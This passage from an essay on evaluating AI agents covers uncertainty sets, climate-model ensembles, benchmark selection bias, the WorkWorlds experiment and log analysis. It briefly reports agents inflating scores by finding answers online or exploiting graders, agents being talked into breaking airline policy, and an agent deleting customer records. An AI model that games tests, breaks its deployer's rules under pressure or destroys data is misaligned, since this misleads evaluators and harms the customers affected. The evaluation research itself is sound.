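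*Distributionally robust optimisation* picks the option with the highest worst-case score over a set like these. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses it to choose instructions for a language model. The original InstructZero searches for the instruction with the best average score on one evaluation distribution, while Li's version searches for the best worst-case score in a ball of distributions around that one. Mean accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with gains on 18 tasks and losses on six. The abstract reports a gain of 25 to 30 points on rewriting text in a formal style, but the results section reports five, so the smaller figures are the ones to rely on. Li fixed the radius at 0.1 but describes the ball as a KL ball in most of the paper and as a Wasserstein ball in the implementation details, and a radius of 0.1 means quite different things for the two.

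### Mixtures of known groups

A third construction starts from groups whose distributions evaluators have observed, and admits every blend of them:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_g \lambda_g P_g:\ \lambda_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g\lambda_g=1\Big\}$$

Suppose the supplier has a year of logs from three customers. An accountancy firm's requests are 45% tidy, 45% cluttered and 10% email, which gives a pass rate of 68.25%. An engineering firm's requests match the reference mix above, which gives 63.25%. A law firm's are 25% tidy, 50% cluttered and 25% email, which gives 60%. The pass rate for any blend of these customers is a weighted average of their pass rates, so the limits are the lowest and highest of the three, 60% and 68.25%.

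This is the narrowest of the ranges, and it rules out combinations that no customer has shown. It also keeps other distinctive features of each customer's requests, which the three class labels would lose. But it assumes that future customers will resemble blends of present ones. The set excludes an office that keeps nearly everything in email, even though the supplier could probably find one within a week.

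Small groups can also make the worst case look worse than it is. If twenty customers each have 50 scored requests and a true pass rate of 65%, chance alone would typically put the lowest measured rate near 52%. An evaluator who took that as the worst case would be reporting sampling noise, so groups need to be large, or their estimates need to be pulled towards the overall average.

### Choosing the size

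Sampling error in the records can justify part of a set's size. With three classes and $n$ randomly drawn records, a KL ball needs a radius of roughly $3/n$ to cover sampling error with 95% confidence. A thousand records would justify a radius of about 0.003, and 30 records would justify about 0.1.

Once there are many records, change in use matters far more than sampling error. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of use for fixing broken code fell while the shares for operating software, writing and data analysis rose. With all other uses grouped into one class, the KL divergence of the later mix from the earlier one is about 0.09. A radius of 0.1 therefore looks reasonable for forecasting that product's use half a year ahead. A radius based only on sampling error would be about thirty times too small, even with just a thousand records.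 One product over one period is limited evidence, but an evaluator with a year of logs can do the same calculation for any agent.

Beyond that, someone has to set the limits by judgement, and suppliers benefit from small sets. A supplier that lowers the maximum email share from 30% to 20% raises its guaranteed pass rate from 57.5% to 61%. It would be better for the buyer to have the final say on the limits, because it bears the failures. This is easiest when the limits are ranges on named classes, since a buyer may well know how many of its own files are in email, while few people have an intuition for a KL radius.

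### Probabilities, sets or possibilities

Climate researchers disagree about what scientists should publish when their models are imperfect. Some defend a single probability distribution for the future climate, and others defend a list of possibilities without probabilities. Still others defend a set of distributions, which is a compromise between the two.

Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues for using probabilities. All scientific models are idealised, and many are informative anyway. Treating their results as mere possibilities discards knowledge, but a single distribution may overstate what is known, and which error is worse depends on the use. Dethier compares vague statements to rounding, which scientists should do only at the end of a calculation. Even if models were random draws, it would take fourteen of them to have an even chance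 of including an outcome with a true probability of 5%, so a list of what the models produced will tend to lack the extreme cases that people worry about. Probabilities can be adjusted for a known bias of this kind.

A sample of fourteen test offices has only about an even chance of including a kind of office that makes up 5% of offices. A probability distribution can still assign some probability to kinds of office the sample missed.

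One reason to report a set of possibilities instead of probabilities is that the probabilities may have little evidence behind them. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, ran hundreds of versions of one climate model with doubled carbon dioxide. The change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from −28% to +20% across the versions. They present these results as a set of possibilities and call the range "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty", because further experiments would probably widen it.

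They also show why it doesn't help to declare all the versions equally likely. One setting in the model is the speed at which ice falls through clouds. Modellers could instead specify how long the ice stays in the cloud, and the simulations would be identical. But spreading probability evenly over speeds gives very different results from spreading it evenly over times.

The same thing happens with office clutter. Suppose evaluators know only that a firm has between one and nine obsolete drafts for every current file. If they spread probability evenly over the number of drafts per current file, there is a 50% chance of more than five. They could just as reasonably spread it evenly over the share of files that are current, which runs from 10% to 50%, but then the chance of more than five drafts per current file is only 17%.

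Katzav, Thompson and colleagues also consider the middle position in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. Some earlier researchers had collected published probability distributions for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) and reported the envelope around them. This preserves the disagreement between studies, which averaging would hide. Katzav and colleagues object that the published distributions may not cover everything compatible with current knowledge, so the edges of the set are partly arbitrary too, and they prefer to work with possibilities instead of probabilities.

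Possibilities can have degrees. A possibility function gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and the possibility of "either A or B" is the larger of the two numbers, where exclusive probabilities would add:

$$\Pi(A\cup B)=\max\big(\Pi(A),\Pi(B)\big)$$

One group of researchers treated a sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 as fully possible under high emissions, and values outside that range as less possible. When ten related models agree on a result, it counts as no more possible than if one model had produced it, so shared errors can't inflate confidence. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, adds that a low probability is a poor way to express doubt about whether something can happen at all. Huge volcanic eruptions are known to be rare, whereas it is unsettled whether Antarctic ice cliffs could collapse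 fast enough to add much to sea level this century. Giving both a "low probability" would hide that difference.

A list of possibilities needs a rule for what to include. In *What's the worst case* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz counts a scenario as possible if it is consistent with everything people know. Katzav wants a standard that scientists can apply, and requires only that a scenario be consistent with approximate knowledge of how the system basically works. An office with 60% of its work in email is clearly possible on either standard, but listing it does not help a buyer decide how much to worry about it.

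Katzav replies to Dethier that the problem was always the lack of a reliable way to tell what a climate model's past successes imply about its predictions, rather than idealisation itself. Scientists cannot reliably tell because the models themselves are their main tool for working this out. For instance, in models from around 2010, a major Atlantic current collapsed this century only when modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused past collapses. Nobody could tell how much this flaw distorted the forecasts.

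This argument is much weaker for agents whose use evaluators can observe. Katzav and colleagues accept probabilities where forecasters can test them repeatedly against new data, as in weather forecasting, provided the system isn't changing too fast. An insurer whose agent reads one fixed form can forecast the mix of claims each month and check the forecast, so a single distribution is fine. Forecasting the use of a new general-purpose agent is more like forecasting the climate, because the agent's users will change before evaluators have many forecasts to check. Records can then support little more than limits on the shares of known classes. Evaluators can list separately the changes that nobody can quantify, such as customers starting to connect the agent to other firms' agents.

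### Should emission scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists have had a very similar argument about emissions, where the unknown is human behaviour. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions, developed with six computer models, and declined to say which were more likely. Critics objected that policymakers need to know how likely each outcome is to manage the risk, and would have to make up their own odds if experts didn't provide them. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

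Stainforth and colleagues gave a different reason for not assigning probabilities to future emissions. Emissions depend on what people decide, just as the risk of drowning depends on whether a swimmer chooses a shallow pool or a beach with a strong undertow. The swimmer needs to know how dangerous each place is and has no use for the probability of going there. On this view, scientists should report the consequences of each choice.

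Separate pass rates are useful to someone who chooses where an agent will work, such as a firm deciding which departments will get one. But a city planning a sea wall doesn't choose the world's emissions, and a supplier doesn't choose its customers' filing habits. They have to forecast these conditions, so it is reasonable for them to ask for probabilities.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions that would produce each standard scenario with the emissions in probabilistic runs of four models of the economy and energy system. Scenarios whose emissions occur often in those runs count as relatively likely. These estimates are only as good as the distributions that the economic modellers put in. An evaluator could similarly simulate how customers adopt an agent, but the results would also depend on the quality of the inputs.

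### Arbitrary or too wide

Critics of uncertainty sets have two complaints. The first is that the limits are arbitrary, since nobody can show that the upper limit for email should be 30% rather than 35%. The second is that the results become useless if evaluators widen the limits until they feel safe. This complaint is old. In 1954, three statisticians suggested that surveys should allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause. One of them, William Cochran, later played the idea down because the resulting errors were "too large to be useful".

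The ceiling on email's share is arbitrary, but its effect on the worst case is easy to measure. Each extra point on the ceiling lowers the worst-case pass rate by 0.35 points, because it moves a point of work from cluttered folders to email, where the pass rate is 35 points lower. With a ceiling of 35%, the worst case is 55.75%. Evaluators can publish the 0.35-point slope next to the range. The single figure of 63.25% also depends on shares that others could dispute, but reporting it alone doesn't show how much it depends on them.

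Manski replies that a wide range is sometimes what the evidence supports, and that researchers who narrow it with assumptions they can't defend are offering "incredible certitude". Another advantage of weak assumptions is that people who disagree about stronger ones can still accept the result.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. With the unlisted class included, the office agent passes between 54.6% and 72.2% of tasks. Without further research, a buyer who needs 50% can go ahead and one who needs 75% should not. Only buyers with a threshold in between need more evidence, and they can use the set to decide what to measure. Learning that the email share is 15% would shrink the range for the three listed classes from 13.25 points to 3.75. Learning that the tidy share is 35% would shrink it only to 8.75, so these buyers should spend their money on counting email offices.

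The objection is strongest when the set covers so many unlisted cases that every plausible threshold falls within the range. If 40% of the work fits no tested class, the range runs from 34.5% to 82.5%. A range that wide is useless for choosing an agent, but it is a good reason to test more of the work before buying one.

### Choosing between agents

Suppose the buyer can also get a rival agent that is weaker in orderly offices but better with email. It passes 65% of tasks in tidy folders, 62% in cluttered ones and 50% in email. Across the same set of mixes, its pass rate ranges from 59% to 62.9%, compared with 57.5% to 70.75% for the original agent. Neither agent is better in every mix, so the buyer needs a decision rule.

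- The *worst-case* rule (or maximin) picks the agent with the higher minimum.
- *Minimax regret* looks at how much the buyer could lose by having picked the wrong agent. The regret of a choice in some mix is the gap between its score and the best available score in that mix, and the rule picks the agent whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Averaging* puts probabilities on the mixes and picks the agent with the higher expected score. Scores are proportional to shares, so only the average mix matters. Here it is the reference mix of 35% tidy, 45% cluttered and 20% email.

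| Rule | Original agent | Rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: lowest pass rate | 57.5% | 59% | Rival |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 1.5 points | 7.85 points | Original |
| Averaging: pass rate in the average mix | 63.25% | 60.65% | Original |

The worst-case rule gives up as much as 7.85 points in offices with tidy folders to gain 1.5 points in offices full of email. That may be right if a pass rate below 58% would be a disaster, for instance because staff would stop checking the agent's work properly. Minimax regret seems more sensible when each failure wastes only a few minutes. Averaging uses the most information and depends most on the weights. With an average mix of 22% tidy, 50% cluttered and 28% email, the rival would come out 0.8 points ahead.

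Regrets have to be calculated by comparing the agents in the same mix. Subtracting the rival's worst score from the original's best gives 11.75 points, which overstates the largest possible regret from choosing the rival because the two scores occur in different mixes.

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) apply minimax regret to climate policy in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*. They treat several climate models as possibly correct, without weighting them, and look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, counting both the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. A policy-maker who used the worst-case rule would look only at the most alarming model and ignore how much a policy wastes if a milder model is right.

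Under minimax regret, the best choice can also be to split the work between the agents. Manski shows this for medical treatments, where giving each treatment to some of the patients limits the harm if either one proves to be the wrong choice. If the buyer sends a random 16% of requests to the rival and the rest to the original agent, the largest regret falls from 1.5 points to about 1.26, which hardly justifies running two systems. If the buyer can tell in advance which requests involve email, sending those to the rival and the rest to the original agent would work much better, and would beat either agent alone in every mix in the set.

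## Test suites assembled from what is available

The ranges for the office agent were calculated as if its pass rate in each kind of office were known. Those rates come from test environments, which evaluators usually assemble from whatever they can get, such as public code, websites they can copy, and files donated by companies. Such a collection, like CMIP's archive of climate models, is an *ensemble of opportunity*, meaning that nobody sampled its members from a larger population according to a plan.

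### What the spread of an available ensemble means

A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the opinion of the whole electorate, because every voter had a known chance of selection. The climate models in CMIP were not sampled this way. Its third phase had 23 models from 16 institutions, and Knutti, Furrer and colleagues explain in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* that a centre took part if it had the interest and the resources. Most centres sent only the version they considered best, so the archive probably lacked many models that scientists could have defended. Other centres sent several versions of one model, which gave them more weight in a simple average.

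If six of the 23 models project drier summers in a region, the probability of drier summers there is not 6/23, because adding a model from another centre would change the fraction without changing the climate. According to guidance from an IPCC expert meeting (2010), the spread of such an ensemble is "rarely a direct measure of uncertainty".

Knutti and colleagues describe a case in which a result was misleading only because different sets of models had run each scenario. Climate projections for 2100 seemed more uncertain under two lower emission scenarios than under the highest one, although uncertainty normally grows with warming. This happened because fewer models had run the highest scenario. Among the models that had run all three, the spread under the lower scenarios was much smaller.

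The range of model results can be too narrow when every model lacks the same process. Permafrost, or permanently frozen ground, holds roughly twice as much carbon as the atmosphere and releases some of it as it thaws. Schädel, Rogers and colleagues report in *Earth system models must include permafrost carbon processes* that only two of eleven Earth system models in the IPCC's sixth assessment represented this carbon, and both used the same land model. None of the eleven included abrupt thaw, in which melting ice makes the ground collapse. Abrupt thaw could raise carbon emissions from permafrost by up to 40%, and agreement among the eleven models is not evidence against such an increase.

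The range can also be too wide, even among models whose range was too narrow on another question. In 18% of the models in CMIP's sixth phase, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). A review of temperature records, past climates and physical processes had found a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 2.2°C and 4.9°C. Depending on the scenario, the plain average of the models gives 0.2 to 0.7°C more warming by 2100 than the IPCC's assessment, which took the other evidence into account.

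Researchers have disagreed about which problem dominates. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) argued that the CMIP3 ensemble's spread was most likely too small because the models were similar and shared defects, and that scientists should widen it. A blog post, *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010), replied that such claims rest on fundamentally flawed methods.

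Knutti and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a set of climate models. If each model is the truth plus an independent random error, the average of 23 models has an uncertainty of only about a fifth of their spread ($1/\sqrt{23}$). If each model is instead one possible future for the Earth, the uncertainty is about as wide as the spread. The way CMIP collects models gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, so researchers have to assume one.

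### How work gets into agent tests

Evaluators need tasks that they can describe in writing, repeat and score. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined which kinds of work are covered by 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations, and human annotators largely agreed with its choices. The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work is 70% digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", since evaluators favour work with clear instructions and easily verified results.

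Employment is a poor proxy for a deployment distribution, though. In the usage studies described earlier, computer and mathematical work made up 29% or more of AI use, so the concentration on programming is less odd than it looks when compared with employment. It is still a serious problem for a law firm deciding whether to buy an agent.

Selection distorts a pass rate only if it is related to how well the agent does. Let $\pi(s)$ be the relative chance that a situation from real use ends up in the test suite. If agents perform in each tested situation as they would in real use, the error in the pass rate is

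$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[m(a,s)]-T(a)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\pi(s),\,m(a,s)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi(s)]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the deployment distribution. Suppose half of a firm's tasks have results that a program can check, and the agent passes 80% of those and 50% of the rest. If checkable tasks are nine times as likely to enter the suite, the suite gives 77% and the firm gets 65%. An evaluator who knew $\pi(s)$ could correct the error by reweighting, but hardly anyone records which tasks they passed over.

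Random selection is rare even where it would be easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, most of them not specifically for agents. Of these, 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

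The effects of selection are clearest in software, because so much code is public. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent has to write a fix for each one, which automated tests then check. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that people have reviewed. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, consider it one of the best public tests of coding agents but point out that it mostly contains simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

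Public code is also available to the companies that train the models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. Models don't have this advantage on a firm's private code, so their scores on public projects probably overstate how well they would do on private ones.

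Automatic grading determines what counts as success as well as which tasks are included. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of the twelve projects review fixes that had passed the automated tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half. In practice, a contributor can revise a rejected fix, but an 80% score still does not mean that 80% of fixes are ready to use.

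Web tasks have to be repeatable, which is difficult on a live site. Shops change their stock, and an agent that completes a purchase alters the site for the next run. WebArena, one of the 43 benchmarks, avoids this problem by using copies of websites that evaluators host and can reset. But a hosted shop has no real payments or other customers, and its design doesn't change over time.

### The WorkWorlds experiment

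In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much scores change when an expert chooses the files for each task, as in many office benchmarks. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from records that a real company donated, rewriting them so that none matched a real product or person. They gave each of six employee positions its own permissions, so that an employee in quality control, for instance, could see 775 files.

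Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. The tasks had 72 scoring criteria in total. For every task, each expert also picked the files an agent would need, without renaming, summarising or reorganising anything. They picked 7 to 11 files per task, which for four of the tasks was about 1% of what the employee could see.

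Three agents (Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) then each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 192 runs. In four of the attempts, the agent had everything the employee could see. In the other four, it had only files hand-picked by an expert, with two attempts for each expert's selection. The instructions, criteria, grader and computing budget stayed the same.

| | Hand-picked files | Everything the employee could see | Difference (95% interval) |
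|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% | 8.7 points (1.0 to 15.6) |
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% | 17.6 points (10.3 to 24.3) |
| Criteria passed once it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% | −1.5 points (no interval given) |

The whole difference seems to come from how often agents find the evidence. When everything was available, agents read nearly twice as many files and records per run as they did with hand-picked files (28.6 against 15.2), yet missed the evidence more often. Hua and Lian calculate that if agents had found it as often as they did with hand-picked files, they would have passed 78.4% of criteria, slightly more than they passed with those files. The calculation is suggestive but not conclusive, because the evidence agents find unaided may belong to the easier criteria.

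Hand-picking can also make a task harder. In one of the eight tasks, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files, although they found the evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that help make sense of the evidence. In another task, one expert's selection at first lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on. Hua and Lian noticed this and had the expert add the file before the runs. Without that check, every agent would have been marked as failing all 14 criteria.

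Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate within a task by 6.6 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 9.2). Hua and Lian point out that this is a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. But much of the 6.6 points may be chance. It is an average of absolute differences, which can't be negative, so random variation between runs always pushes it above zero. In three of the eight tasks the experts had picked the same files, and the pass rates still differed by at least 1.2 points. If each criterion had an independent 77% chance of passing, two identical selections would differ by nearly 7 points on average with this number of runs. The real noise is probably smaller, because agents almost always pass some criteria and almost never pass others, but the experiment is too small to separate the noise from the experts' influence. The missing document is better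 evidence that the choice of expert matters.

The gaps between agents changed too:

| Agent | Hand-picked files | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but Opus leads Grok by 14.2 points when the agents can see everything and by only 7.7 with hand-picked files. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Opus's advantage lies in finding evidence, which hand-picking makes unnecessary. That is plausible, but the 6.5-point change in the lead has a rough standard error of 5 points. The explanation also fits GPT-5.6 Sol's results poorly. Its access to evidence improved the most with hand-picked files, by 22.3 points, but its pass rate rose by only about 7 points. The best agent differed between the two conditions in three of the eight tasks, where each comparison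 uses 20 to 56 scores per agent and condition.

Eight tasks in one company are a small basis for any general figure. Hua and Lian calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks and warn that, with only eight tasks, the intervals may not have 95% coverage. Pharmaceutical companies have unusually many long documents, so the penalty for searching could be smaller elsewhere. Nobody changed any files during a run, and it is unclear what would happen if experts picked 10% of the files instead of 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria, including those for its own answers, although human experts who rechecked 240 scores found no sign that it favoured itself.

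The direction of the main result is more certain than its size, since the difference stayed between 6.4 and 11.8 points whichever task Hua and Lian left out. If the office agent's supplier had tested it on hand-picked files, and the same 8.7-point error applied, the true range would be about 49% to 62% rather than 57.5% to 70.75%. Hua and Lian recommend reporting how evaluators selected a benchmark's files and, where possible, how scores change when somebody else selects them.

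### Obstacles that agents' logs reveal

A score doesn't show why an agent failed. *Log analysis* is the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs, including tool calls and error messages. Kirgis and colleagues used it to collect examples of test scores that misrepresent agents.

Some scores were too low because of the test. A reported scoring bug in one benchmark led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some studies errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Time limits can also turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in accuracy. Other scores were too high because agents found the answers to security puzzles in blog posts, or read the later history of a code project, which contained the fix.

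Kirgis and colleagues studied in detail τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, using a database and a policy document. They searched the results of 13 models, the newest from late 2025, for tasks that almost no model passed or that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones. Language models then read the logs and judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked every flagged task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

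The models' average chance of passing a task all five times was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of the rise comes from the method, because a search that starts with tasks no model passes will tend to remove hard tasks along with broken ones. The manual check should have limited this, but 40.0% may still be somewhat too high.

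Whether evaluators should remove an obstacle depends on whether it also exists in real use:

| Obstacle | Where agents meet it | Effect on the score as a guide to use |
|---|---|---|
| Grader that rejects correct answers | Tests only | Too low |
| Time limit much tighter than a user would set | Tests only | Too low |
| Answer available online or in the project's history | Tests only | Too high |
| Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) | Live websites | Too high if the tests use clean copies |

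Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which CAPTCHAs and pop-ups held agents back on real websites even as their other abilities improved. Removing these obstacles from a test gives a cleaner measure of browsing skill but overstates what the agent can do for a customer. If a firm gives its agent approved access to a supplier's site, however, tests on the public site with its CAPTCHAs would understate the agent's success.

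Logs can also show that two agents with similar scores would perform quite differently with other users. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal benchmark scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules. If an airline's customers argued more than the simulated ones, the gap between the two agents would be much bigger than the gap in their scores.

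Log analysis also has limits. Language models do much of the reading and can misjudge what they read, so Kirgis and colleagues want people to validate a sample of the models' labels. The logs also cover only what happened in the tests. For example, an agent tested only on hosted copies of websites will have no CAPTCHAs in its logs.

### What available suites can support

The main argument for available suites is cost. The WorkWorlds study cost about $18,000, or $2,250 per task, and took roughly 110 hours of experts' time. By contrast, the research organisation Epoch AI packaged SWE-bench Verified so that all 500 tasks run in 62 minutes on a single large machine, with model fees as an additional cost. A developer can repeat that run after every significant change to an agent. If the budget covers either eight realistic tasks or 500 convenient ones, the convenient ones are often the better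 choice for checking whether a change has broken something.

These test suites are also repeatable. Everyone who uses the packaged software starts from the same files, so a second laboratory can check a surprising score. But scores can still differ slightly between laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "flawed", Epoch runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its systems. An agent that passes 400 of those scores 82.6%, but on all 500 it could score anywhere from 80.0% to 83.2%. The ranking of two agents a point apart may therefore depend on which laboratory tested them.

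Comparisons between agents are safer than absolute scores, because an error that affects both agents equally cancels out. If the suite overstates agent $a$'s performance in use by $b_a$ points and agent $c$'s by $b_c$, the measured gap between them is wrong by $b_a-b_c$. In WorkWorlds, hand-picking files raised the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed (19.8 points with everything in view, 19.1 with hand-picked files). Grok gained about twice as much as Opus, and the gap between Grok and Opus nearly halved. A 20-point lead on an available suite is therefore decent evidence that one agent is better at similar work, but a five-point lead may disappear in a different environment.

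OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Such a large rise is strong evidence that agents got better at tasks of this type, but it doesn't show that their pass rate on work at a firm with private code also rose by 57 points.

Available suites best support claims about what an agent can do at all. If an agent fixes a difficult bug, and evaluators confirm from its log that it didn't look up the answer or exploit the grader, then it can fix bugs of that difficulty, regardless of how the evaluators found the task. Likewise, a single run in which an agent deletes a customer's records shows that this can happen. To learn which features of an office make such deletions more likely, an evaluator has to change those features one at a time or in planned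 combinations.

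## Varying environments by design

A *designed ensemble* is a set of models or test environments made by systematically varying chosen factors. A suite assembled from whatever environments are available is a poor substitute because its factors may vary together. For example, if the suite's cluttered offices are also the ones with lax permissions, testers can't tell whether clutter or lax permissions makes agents delete customers' records. Climate modellers build designed ensembles by rerunning one model many times, and they have studied how many runs are needed and which uncertainties this method leaves out.

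### Rerunning one climate model

Full climate models are too slow for such studies. One simulation of 80 to 100 years can take a month or two on a high-performance computer, according to de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025), in *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*. They and others use a miniature model with five equations, three for the atmosphere and two for the ocean. Like the full models, it is chaotic, but a laptop can run a thousand simulations of 200 years each in two to five hours.

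Daron and Stainforth (2013), in *On predicting climate under climate change*, started this model 10,000 times from very slightly different states and treated the distribution of results as the right answer. They scored smaller ensembles by their largest error in the probability of exceeding any temperature threshold. A score of 0.2 means that, for some threshold, the ensemble might put the chance of exceeding it at 30% when the true figure is 50%.

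CMIP's fifth phase asked centres for as few as three runs. Researchers usually pool the results over 30 years to get 90 data points from three runs. In the miniature model, the median error of a pooled sample was at least 0.16 for ocean temperature and 0.27 for salinity, while 90 separate runs, all sampled at the same moment, had a median error of 0.09. Adding runs to the pooled sample didn't solve the problem, because the distribution shifted during the 30 years and the estimate converged on the wrong distribution. When Daron and Stainforth imposed a steady "climate change" on the model, ensembles of nine or fewer runs gave very poor estimates, and it took about 300 separate runs to bring the median error below 0.05.

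The starting state can matter for a long time. *The evolution of a non-autonomous chaotic system under non-periodic forcing* (de Melo Viríssimo, Stainforth and Bröcker, 2023) found that the atmosphere in a miniature climate model stops depending on its starting state within a few years, while ocean temperature takes much longer and salinity longer still. Other researchers had found that even fast atmospheric variables took over 150 years in a more complex Earth model. An ensemble that starts close to one state therefore describes what may follow from that state, and a different state needs its own ensemble.

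De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth compared varied starting states with varied parameters, using 1,001 runs for each ensemble. They first varied five parameters, chosen by judgement, by around 1%, and the results looked much like those from varied starting states. When they varied 14 parameters by around 1%, the spread was far wider, with the standard deviation of ocean temperature at times more than 350% above its level with varied starting states. Most of the difference came from one parameter they had originally overlooked, the reference temperature difference between land and sea.

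They also counted extreme runs, defined as those more than three standard deviations from the average of the varied-start ensemble. By year 120, about 20% of the runs with all 14 parameters varied were extreme. The percentages from varying the overlooked parameter alone and varying only the other 13 added up to just 15%. This shows that researchers can't work out how common extremes are by changing one thing at a time and adding up the results. It doesn't prove that the parameters interact, because two independent sources of spread can together push more runs past a fixed threshold than the sum of what each does alone.

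To separate the sources of spread, researchers can cross them, which means running every version of the model from every starting state. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) does this with another miniature model and splits the variance into three parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{start}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

The last term is the spread that arises only from particular pairings of a start with a model version.

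### The same ensembles in agent tests

Each kind of climate ensemble has a counterpart in agent testing:

| Climate ensemble | Agent test | Uncertainty it reaches | Uncertainty it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, many starting states | Repeated trials of one task in one environment | Chance differences between attempts | Performance in any other environment |
| One model, many parameter values | One environment with different clutter, permissions or faults | Sensitivity to the factors that evaluators varied | Factors they left fixed, and the builder's own assumptions |
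| Models from different centres | Environments from different builders | Effects of the builders' choices | Errors that all the builders share |

With nine trials of one task, the standard error of the pass rate can be as high as 17 percentage points. With 300 trials, it is less than 3. But pooling trials from a month in which the supplier updated the agent is a mistake, because more trials then give a more precise average over the old and new versions, and that average may not describe either one.

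If an agent keeps notes between tasks or works in folders that fill up, its working conditions change gradually with use. Trials that all start from one snapshot measure how the agent performs soon after that point. To measure performance in the sixth month of use, an evaluator needs snapshots from offices that have been using the agent for that long.

If the total number of runs is fixed and new environments cost nothing, it follows from the variance formula given earlier that the average score is most precise with as many environments as possible and one trial in each. Building environments does cost money, though. If an environment costs $c_e$ and a trial costs $c_t$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

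$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_e}{c_t}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}$$

trials per environment. If an environment costs 100 times as much as a trial and the two variances are equal, that is ten trials in each.

### Choosing factors, ranges and runs

A design starts with a list of factors to vary, and the overlooked climate parameter is a good reason to make that list long at first. Evaluators can vary twenty factors a little in a small first round, then drop the ones that make no difference. Experts would probably have included clutter and permissions anyway, so the first round is mainly for testing details they might overlook, such as the date format in a spreadsheet.

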